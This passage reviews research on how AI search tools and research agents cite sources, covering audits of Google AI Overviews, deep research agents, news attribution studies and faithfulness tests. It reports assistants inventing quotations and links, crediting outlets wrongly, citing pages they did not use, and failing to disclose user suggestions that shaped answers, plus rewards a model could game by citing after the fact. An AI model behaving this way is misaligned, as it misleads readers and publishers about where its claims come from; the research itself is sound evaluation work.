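These figures exclude the 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. Including them gives a measure closer to citation recall, with about 40% of factual statements supported by a citation, using the corrected rate. Another 2,618 statements could not be judged because some of their cited pages were unreadable. If all of these were supported, the share would be 48%. Overviews lacked sources more often for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

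How well sources supported an overview also had almost no correlation (0.01) with its combined score for accuracy and completeness under the physicians' criteria. Overviews with no sources scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with sources. A later section discusses one possible reason, that the sources had little influence on the answers.

### Why the three audits disagree

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
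|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Searches | Difficult factual questions | Trending searches | Health questions |
| Text checked | Linked passages | Full text of every page the overview cites | Pages cited for the statement |
| Grader | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi |
| Supported | 67% of claims | 89% of claims | 57% of cited statements, after correction |

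The subject matter doesn't explain the gap between the last two audits, since health was the best category in the trending searches, with 94.8% of claims supported. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder and that the choice of grader may have mattered. Difficulty probably explains only a little of the gap. With HallOumi as the grader, support was 52.2% for their simplest questions and 46.3% for their most complex, and a separate analysis of 1,714 short questions gave similar results to the full set.

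The rules for matching claims with pages probably matter more. Suppose an overview cites eight pages and attaches the wrong one to a sentence. Xu and colleagues would count the sentence as supported if any of the other seven backed it, while Agnoli and colleagues would not. Xu and colleagues also split sentences into single facts, which tends to raise the share counted as supported, as in the honey example.

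Both rules are reasonable, since a reader may check only the page linked beside a sentence or open all eight to look for the evidence. Google may also have changed the product between April and September. Running both methods on the same overviews would show how much of the gap comes from measurement.

### Deep research agents in 2026

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents. Each model ran in the researchers' own agent, with the same kind of web search and instructions, so the companies' deep research products may do better or worse. For each citation, a program checked whether the link worked. A model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts.

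| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
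| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Every GPT-5.4 link worked, and nearly all led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half of the pages supported the claim they were cited for (last two columns). A reader who clicks a link and reads only the headline would miss most of these errors.

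The scoring rules probably make the last column too low. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage, including any it was not meant to cover. The study also grades each page separately, so two pages that support a claim only when combined would both fail, while Liu and colleagues would count both.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain because each result is probably based on about 30 queries, rather than the 130 described in the study. The published share of queries for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, and shares of 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 queries. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse than their predecessors, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but a few bad reports could account for much of the difference.

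Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching the agents could do. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the decline in supported claims to information overload, meaning that a model combining more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

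That is plausible, and it would help explain why most of the deep research modes in *DeepTRACE* did badly, but the experiment does not show what caused the decline. An agent that searches more may also write longer passages with one citation at the end, and the program would apply that citation to more sentences. Having people check a sample of reports from both ends of the range would help.

Errors can enter a long report at several stages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026) studies a system in which one agent plans the work, several others research parts of it and write short notes, and another writes the report. Annotators compare each sentence of the report with the plan and the notes. If a sentence matches a note that misreports a web page, the researching agent made the mistake, and instructing the writing agent to be more careful would not fix it.

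*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a report can score well for quality even when individual citations can't be verified. Its examples include a benchmark that scores report quality separately from citation accuracy.

### Legal research tools

Legal research tools search collections of cases and statutes, and some companies have advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial tools of this kind hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and another study in which general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58%. Because the figures come from separate studies, comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much retrieval helps. The evaluation of the commercial tools dates from 2025 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about the versions lawyers use now.

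The 17% to 33% should not be read as a rate of invented cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a September position paper, summarizes research on these tools as showing that retrieval reduces "incorrect or misgrounded answers" without eliminating them, and a misgrounded answer may cite a real case that does not support it. The rate is also per query, so it isn't comparable with the per-citation rates above.

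The position paper argues that whether a legal authority supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case, as well as on its text. For example, an answer to a tenant in Ohio might accurately quote a Texas decision, or cite a ruling that a higher court has since reversed. Either citation would pass an audit that only compared the sentence with the text of the decision.

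Automated grading is also risky here. *Is this Citation on Point?* (August 2026) tested whether leading models can check legal citations and found that they tend to mistake similarity of topic for support. For example, a model may approve a case cited for a specific rule about eviction notices because the case is about eviction notices, even if it doesn't establish that rule. An audit of legal tools that relied on such a model would probably undercount errors, so lawyers would need to read at least a sample of the cases.

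## How AI assistants attribute news and choose their sources

News organizations and journalism researchers have run several tests of how AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini that can search the web) cite the news. The tests check whether the assistant credits the right outlet and whether the cited page supports the answer. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news, up three percentage points in a year, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026).

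### The European broadcasters' study

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led the largest of these tests. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting, such as "Use NPR sources where possible."

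The broadcasters' journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions without seeing the assistants' names. They graded each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a point of view that the source lacked. For each criterion, they chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

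Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common significant issue (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

| Assistant | Answers graded | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% |
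| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the 31%. The published counts for the other three assistants give a combined rate of 18%. On accuracy, all four were close, between 18% and 22%.

An answer could fail the sourcing grade because it had no links, a link led nowhere, the linked page did not support the claim, or the answer credited a broadcaster with something it had not reported. The 31% is therefore not comparable with citation precision, which measures only whether cited pages support the claims.

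In the study, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, which counted as a significant sourcing issue. About another 30% had links but still had significant sourcing issues, roughly half of all its answers with links. Gemini was therefore much worse than the other assistants even when it gave sources.

Gemini also tended to name a broadcaster without linking to it. When CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires started, Gemini listed the key factors "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none to CBC. Graders found incorrect or unverifiable credits of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded to the request for the broadcaster's sources only by naming the broadcaster in its text. If so, people who ask about the news without naming an outlet would see this error less often.

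The other assistants made odd errors too. Perplexity found nothing on 1tv.ge, the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". In another answer, it listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The other six included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak.

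Quotations were also a problem, with significant inaccuracies in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotations that appear in none of the cited pages and changed the wording of another. Invented quotations are particularly harmful to publishers because readers may blame the outlet named beside them.

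### Changes since the first BBC round

The BBC had published a similar study in February 2025, based on answers from December 2024. The EBU study compares the two rounds using only the BBC's grades, which cover 362 answers in the first and 237 in the second. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing issues fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%.

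A fall of 14 percentage points is probably too large to be chance, but it may be a poor measure of how much the assistants improved. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, which should make the improvement look smaller. The BBC also had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which assistants handle badly, and that would make the improvement look larger.

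Only one of the BBC's answers in the second round had no direct link, so Gemini's missing links were mostly a problem for other broadcasters. The EBU notes that assistants gave direct sources more consistently in English than in other languages, so a test in English alone would have missed much of the problem.

When the EBU (2025) released the study, it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. There seems to have been no new round by July 2026, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published that month, still gives the October 2025 figures. Those figures describe old products, since ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the test and OpenAI had moved free users to GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

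### Publishers as graders

The broadcasters have a stake in the results. Assistants compete with them for readers, CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian news organizations suing OpenAI, and EBU members are pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity. Their journalists also graded how assistants treated their own reporting.

The most likely effect is that graders were strict about small faults. For example, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". Many readers would not care about the difference. The 81% figure includes minor issues, so it is more doubtful than the 45% figure.

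Some features of the study favored the assistants. Project teams rechecked the evidence for every significant issue but apparently did not recheck answers that graders had passed, so they were more likely to correct harsh grades than lenient ones. The broadcasters also lifted any technical blocks that normally keep assistants off their pages. However, everyone who checked the grades worked for a broadcaster or the EBU, which had a stake in the results. Having outsiders regrade a few hundred answers would show how much that stake affected the grades.

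The same journalists graded all four assistants, so a general dislike of assistants would not explain the gap between Gemini and the others. The journalists may sometimes have recognized Gemini by its style, but whether an answer has a link is a question of fact.

### Finding the article behind an excerpt

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) in March 2025, used a test with less room for judgment. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers and picked an excerpt from each by hand. They gave the 200 excerpts to eight AI search tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They counted an answer as fully correct if it had the right article, publisher and address.

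The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 excerpts. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free versions, but they also got more wrong, mainly because they declined less often.

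Grok 3 gave citations that led to error pages for 154 of the 200 prompts, and more than half of Gemini's answers had fabricated or broken links. These rates are far above the 3% to 13% of links that were hallucinated in the research answers described earlier. The articles were all easy to find on Google, so most of the dead links were probably invented rather than outdated. An answer with the right article but a dead link did not count as fully correct, which may account for part of Grok 3's 94% error rate.

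Other links led to copies of articles instead of the originals. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the paper. The publisher of *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages, but ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of one of the paper's articles. CJR gives examples like these but no overall rate. A reader can usually check a claim against a copy, but the original publisher loses the credit and the visit.

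The test can't show that AI tools are worse than search engines in general. The researchers kept only excerpts for which Google returned the original in its first three results, so Google could not fail. A fair comparison would give the same random excerpts to both. Some publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, and declining to answer was often the best response in those cases. The researchers ran each query only once, although the tools' answers vary.

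On a different task, AI tools did better than search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news. They put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims. NPR, one of the 22 broadcasters in the EBU study, reported this result in the chatbots' favour despite its stake as a publisher.

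### Real sources that are unsuitable

Like the recipe blog in the honey example, a source can exist and support the sentence but still be unsuitable for the question. The EBU study has many examples:

- Gemini answered a question about Musk's alleged salute with jokes from a satirical Radio France segment, which it presented as fact.
- Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports.
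- Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006.
- ChatGPT relied on a Reddit thread to explain why East Germans vote for the AfD, a far-right party.
- Gemini used two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy page to explain how long Vladimir Putin has been president. The pages left out the constitutional changes that let him stay.

The study has no separate rate for unsuitable sources. Its sourcing question was whether the cited sources supported the claims, so most of the evidence on suitability is in the graders' comments.

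For *Google Search* (2026), Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode from 19 May to 1 July 2026, using accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Of the more than 2,100 citations it classified, 29% were to Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and other platforms where users post their own material. Only 30% were to sources it considers high-quality, meaning government agencies, universities and peer-reviewed research.

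The other 41% or so are not necessarily bad, since a newspaper or a charity's website would apparently fall outside both groups. Sorting by platform is also crude because it would count a hospital's YouTube video the same as a stranger's. The answers averaged 7.71 citations, so the audit covered roughly 270 answers out of more than 2,600 interactions. The shares could also be different for health questions alone.

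Common Sense Media criticizes Google for formatting all its citations the same way, which makes a forum post look as authoritative as a page from a medical institution. When a tester with a child's account asked about smoking cannabis every morning, AI Overviews passed on Reddit users' advice about strains and doses. Reddit is a terrible source for a child asking about a drug, even if AI Overviews summarized the posts fairly.

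Google told Axios, for *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, that the review used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" and that Google could not reproduce the findings. Different queries could well produce a different mix of sources. Axios also reports that Common Sense receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, both tied to Google's competitors, though Common Sense says funders have no role in its tests. The funding matters less for the 29% figure than for Common Sense's safety ratings, because anyone can check whether an address belongs to Reddit.

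### AI-written pages as sources

An assistant can also cite a page that another model wrote, along with any errors in it. To measure how often this happens, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 distinct links. They could extract text from 19,154 of the pages. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified 3,056 of these (16%) as AI-generated.

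Copilot had the highest rate of AI-generated pages, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). These rates appear to be shares of all the links each engine cited, including pages the researchers could not read, so they are too low to compare with the overall 16%. If 73% of ChatGPT's links were readable, as in the whole sample, about 10% of its readable pages were AI-generated. The paper's figures show a higher share for health queries (16.3%) than for environmental ones (13.3%), although it describes environmental queries as the worst affected.

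The result depends heavily on the detector. Pangram made no errors on 200 texts written by people and 200 that the researchers generated with models, but it missed 33 (31%) of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. GPTZero, a rival detector, missed 32, but the two disagreed on 19 articles. These miss rates are accurate only if models wrote all 105 articles, which nobody has confirmed.

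Allaham and Diakopoulos treat 16% as a lower bound because of these misses. If Pangram misses 31% of AI-written pages and never wrongly flags human-written ones, the true share would be about 23%. False alarms would lower this estimate, but by the Rogan-Gladen formula it stays above 16% as long as Pangram wrongly flags fewer than about 6% of human-written pages.

That seems likely but is not certain. The program wrongly flagged none of the 200 human texts, but those all dated from before 2022. Today's web has many pages that a person wrote and a model then edited or translated, and it is unclear which group these belong in. The researchers looked for a statement about AI use on 200 of the flagged pages and found none, so they could not independently confirm the program's classifications.

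Even a perfect detector would not show which pages are unsuitable. One site with 28 flagged pages was factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and admits it is not perfect. Another was PubMed Central, a US government archive of biomedical papers. A flagged paper there may be sound research whose authors used a model to improve their English. Allaham and Diakopoulos stress that AI-generated text is not necessarily poor.

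Blocking the sites with the most flagged pages would not help much either. The top 35, which include PubMed Central, Reddit and the *Times of India*, held only a quarter of all flagged pages. Most of the rest were on sites with one or two each.

### Why suitability is hard to score

A page that exists can still be a poor source for a particular question. The Kremlin's website is a good source for the Russian government's official position but not for how Putin stayed in office. A Reddit thread may be a reasonable source for what some East Germans think about the AfD, but it can't establish why the region votes as it does.

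For this reason, lists of good and bad websites work poorly. Radio France is a trusted broadcaster, but the page that misled Gemini was comedy. The BBC article on bird flu was presumably fine in 2006. The German broadcaster ARD complained that assistants cited its user forums instead of its news, and both would get the same score on a list that rates whole websites. To catch these errors, a grader has to read the page with the question in mind and check what kind of page it is and when it was published.

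Graders also need a standard for judging sources, and reasonable people disagree about what it should be. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia pages, and CBC argued that assistants should cite public broadcasters and other media directly. That is sensible for a fast-moving story, but Wikipedia is probably as good as a news article, and easier to check, for a fact like the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The graders' stake in the result matters most here because the source they consider better is often their own.

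Seo and colleagues judged whether each source suited the question asked, and found good agreement between a model and human annotators. This agreement shows only that graders can apply the same rule, and someone still has to decide whether that rule should accept Wikipedia.

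## Whether the cited source shaped the answer

As the honey example showed, a citation can fully support a sentence and still be unfaithful. Comparing the sentence with the page cannot reveal this. Testing whether the model used the page requires changing what the model reads and checking whether the answer or the citation changes.

Wallat and colleagues propose two checks of this kind. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited page, the model should change its statement or rely on another source, such as a different page or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant material, the citation should stay in place as long as the answer doesn't change. A faithful citation should pass both checks, but passing them does not prove that a citation is faithful.

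### The planting test

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues published an experiment based on the check with irrelevant material. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
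2. The researchers take a short phrase that carries a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in front of it.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

A phrase like "Emperor penguin" states no fact by itself, so a model that cites passages for their content should not cite a passage just because the phrase was added to it. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the phrase was added to a random passage. The rate was 57% when the phrase was added to a passage the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% when it was added to one the model had cited for something else.

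Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they say that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. The 57% is how often the bait worked after the researchers had planted it. It also apparently leaves out the roughly one-third of cases in which the new answer did not repeat the phrase. If those cases counted as failures, the rate would be 36% to 40%.

The experiment also had no control run with nothing planted, so it is hard to tell how often the model would have cited the passage anyway.

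### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control in September 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The model received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The planted text was always the four consecutive words with the most characters in the model's own sentence.

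Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. Another of the five passages summarized an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of that summary and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

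To find out how much of this the planting caused, they subtract the control rate:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

In the main version of the test, the researchers add the words to a retrieved passage that the model did not cite for the sentence. Removing the words restores the original prompt. The researchers had set the model to give the same answer every time to the same prompt, so the control rate is zero by design.

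| Dataset | Source of passages | Citations that moved | Attributable rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |

The control made a much bigger difference when the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. They had picked the passage because it was cited, so 100% of the answers cited it without the planted words. After planting, 79% to 90% cited it somewhere, a drop of 10 to 21 percentage points. These rates were high because of how the researchers picked the passage, though without the control they would look like terrible behaviour by the models.

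When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations attached to the planted phrase, so their 55% is probably not due to the same artefact.

The two studies still differ widely on passages that the model had not cited, with 57% in one and 3% to 15% in the other. One likely reason is that Command R+ could cite several passages for the same phrase, so it could add the altered passage to its original citation, while Qwen had to replace the original citation. The models and the choice of words also differed.

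The control also has a gap, because it tests passages without the planted words but not passages with four unrelated words appended. Khan and Bhuyan always planted words at the end of a passage, and a model may give extra weight to text there. Planting unrelated words in the same place would show how much of the effect comes from the match with the answer.

### "One citation in seven"

Across the three Wikipedia-based datasets that Khan and Bhuyan tested, 145 of 1,123 citations were unfaithful, or about one in eight. They summarize this as roughly one in seven, which fits Natural Questions and HAGRID but not QAMPARI, where the rate was one in eleven. Across all four datasets, 170 of 1,987 citations were unfaithful, or 8.6%. (The paper gives a pooled rate of 10.7%, which does not follow from its counts.) The rate on the fourth dataset, RAGTruth, was one in 35. That may be the closest to the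 situation of AI search engines, which mostly read ordinary web pages, although Khan and Bhuyan cannot say why it is so low.

The word "unfaithful" is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. A moved citation shows that four matching words can attract a citation, but not that the original citation was unfaithful, since the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article about him. Even the new citation is open to dispute, because the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words and the model had been instructed to use only the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading and did not check the flagged cases by hand.

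Unfaithful citation in deployed search could be more or less common than this rate. Real pages do not usually end with a stray fragment of the answer, so they may mislead a model less often. But the test also misses some unfaithful citations. A model could answer from memory, look carefully for the best match, and cite the article about Ledger both times. It would pass even though its citation was unfaithful from the start.

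The test measures how easily matching words attract a citation in 7-billion-parameter models that read five fixed passages. That can be useful to know. For example, a website owner who wants more citations might try repeating likely answers on a page.

### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model. The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The rewards depended mainly on whether the final answer matched a reference answer. This table gives the attributable rates for the main version of the test:

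| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was clearly better than the base model. The only difference hard to explain by chance was R-Search's 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth, and it did not hold up under a looser way of counting. This is not surprising, because an agent that gives the right answer gets the same reward whichever passage it cites.

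The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. On Natural Questions, a fall of that size would halve the rate, so the study could easily have missed a one-quarter reduction. On RAGTruth, the base rate is 2.9%, so a fall of 7 points is impossible. The result is good evidence that rewarding correct answers does not solve the problem, but it does not rule out a modest benefit.

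The agents had learned in training to run their own searches, which the test did not allow. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, and its citations on those questions might have been better or worse. The test also included no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rewards.

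### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss looked for the internal process that triggers a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, simple factual questions from the PopQA dataset. The model answered each question twice, each time with one short document. In one run, the document contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, it contained an irrelevant fact in the same form. They instructed the model to cite the document only for information taken from it.

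Van Dort and Heuss focused on the point just after the answer, where the model either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. They measured how strongly it preferred the bracket. They then used a method called activation patching, which copies the numbers that one part of the model produces in one run into the other run. If the numbers come from the run with the relevant document, the effect is

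score = (preference after copying − preference with irrelevant document) / (preference with relevant document − preference with irrelevant document)

A score of 0 means copying that part changed nothing. A score of 1 means the model preferred to cite as strongly as if it had the relevant document.

Many parts across the model's layers contributed to citing, and none controlled it alone. Corrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single part typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

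The process seems to start by matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result carries over to "Uganda" in the question. The question was worded the same in both runs, but copying the numbers at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss had expected the model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", to be central to the decision to cite, but it was not among the most decisive influences. They conclude that the citation may depend on a shallow rule that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

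This fits the planting results, but the experiment's design favoured it. Documents about Uganda's capital and another country's capital contain different names, so matching names is enough to tell them apart. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital, like the page on Berlin's nightlife in Wallat and colleagues' example. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they cannot say how much the two processes overlap.

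They did show that the parts they had found affect citing. Increasing the output of those parts by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and reducing it by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. The results were much weaker on 6,808 questions that required several documents, where a 20% increase raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

### Evidence from larger models

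The planting test with a control seems to have covered only these small models so far. Related tests on larger models in several 2026 studies gave mixed results.

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the check in which someone alters the page. They took questions that each of fifteen systems had answered correctly without documents, then supplied a passage edited to support a specific wrong answer. When the prompt allowed the systems to trust their own knowledge over the passage, the seven accessed through companies' interfaces, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, adopted the wrong answer in 8% to 13% of cases on average on questions from the TriviaQA dataset. When the researchers instructed them to put the documents first, the averages rose to 20% to 25%.

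Large models can therefore often answer from memory even when given a page that contradicts them. If they do so just as often when the page agrees with them, many of the citations that support their answers are unfaithful. But a model that rejects a false passage might still have used a true one. The test also didn't ask for citations, so it can't show whether the models would have cited the passages they ignored.

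*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) reports a more favourable result from removing the cited material. It tested an agent built on Mistral-Small-4, a 119-billion-parameter model. The agent answered questions by exploring a knowledge graph, a database of people, places and things and the relations between them. Removing the entries the agent had cited changed 76% of its answers, compared with 31% when the same number of other entries were removed, so the citations clearly pointed to material that affected the answers.

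However, the test had only 25 questions, and the researchers had excluded those the model could answer from memory, where post-rationalization is most likely. The agent also visited about twelve entries per question and cited about two. Removing the entries it visited but didn't cite changed 32% of the answers, so the citations may have left out some of what shaped the answers. Requiring the agent to submit its evidence before its answer did not make the answers depend more on the cited entries (72% changed when those were removed), though a difference of one question means little.

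A page's formatting can also affect how often a large model cites it. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), Selvam and Ghosh saved real search sessions by GPT-5.4 and found 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They had a model rewrite one page from each pair twice, once as plain prose and once with headings and lists, while keeping the facts the same. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the plain one. The difference in how often GPT-5.4 cited the page at all was 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

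Their study also shows why a planting test on a commercial product would need to measure its control rate. When they ran a sample of identical prompts twice, 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a page changed. Khan and Bhuyan could take their control rate as zero because their models always gave the same output for the same prompt, but many commercial systems do not.

Another approach is to ask the model what it relied on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models 1,708 questions, each with a user's suggested answer, and asked for a final line naming any information that the answer depended on. They also asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in those four runs.

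Nine of the eleven models credited suggestions that had influenced their answers in only 1% to 31% of cases. The rate was 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17% for GPT-6.1-sol. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference, so its statements were almost useless for telling which suggestions had mattered.

These figures may not apply to web pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 8% of influential user suggestions but 92% of influential answer keys in its instructions, which suggests that how often a model credits its sources depends heavily on the kind of source. A model may also cite a page more readily than it discloses copying the user.

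*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on legal reasoning. In one task, the name of a precedent was replaced with "Doe v. Roe", and the model's choice of legal holding changed in at most 21.7% of cases. This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness because the text around the name stayed the same, and a careful lawyer might also have chosen the same holding.

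In the September 2026 audit of Google's AI Overviews, Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well the sources supported an overview and the quality of its health advice. This may be because the model wrote much of the advice from memory, so the pages had little influence. The results of *RAG-Stress* make this plausible, but the correlation could also be low because the pages varied in quality. Google could test whether the cited pages influenced the advice by removing them and generating the answers again.

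### Training models to cite what they used

Most rewards for citation do not depend on whether the model used the source. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a reward for search agents that back each fact with cited web content. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler one that counts how many of the right documents the answer cites. A model could earn either reward by answering from memory and then citing a page that matches.

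Developers may also see little reason to keep a citation reward. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a deep research agent with one and removed the reward halfway through training. The agent's average score on four benchmarks then rose slightly, from 60.6 to 61.2.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, offer a reward that does depend on use. They measure how likely the model is to write a statement under two conditions and take the difference:

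reward = log P(statement, given only the cited sentences) − log P(statement, given everything except the cited sentences)

Suppose the probability is 0.5 with only the cited sentences and 0.1 without them. The reward is then ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6. If the model can produce the fact without those sentences, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.45, and the reward falls to about 0.1.

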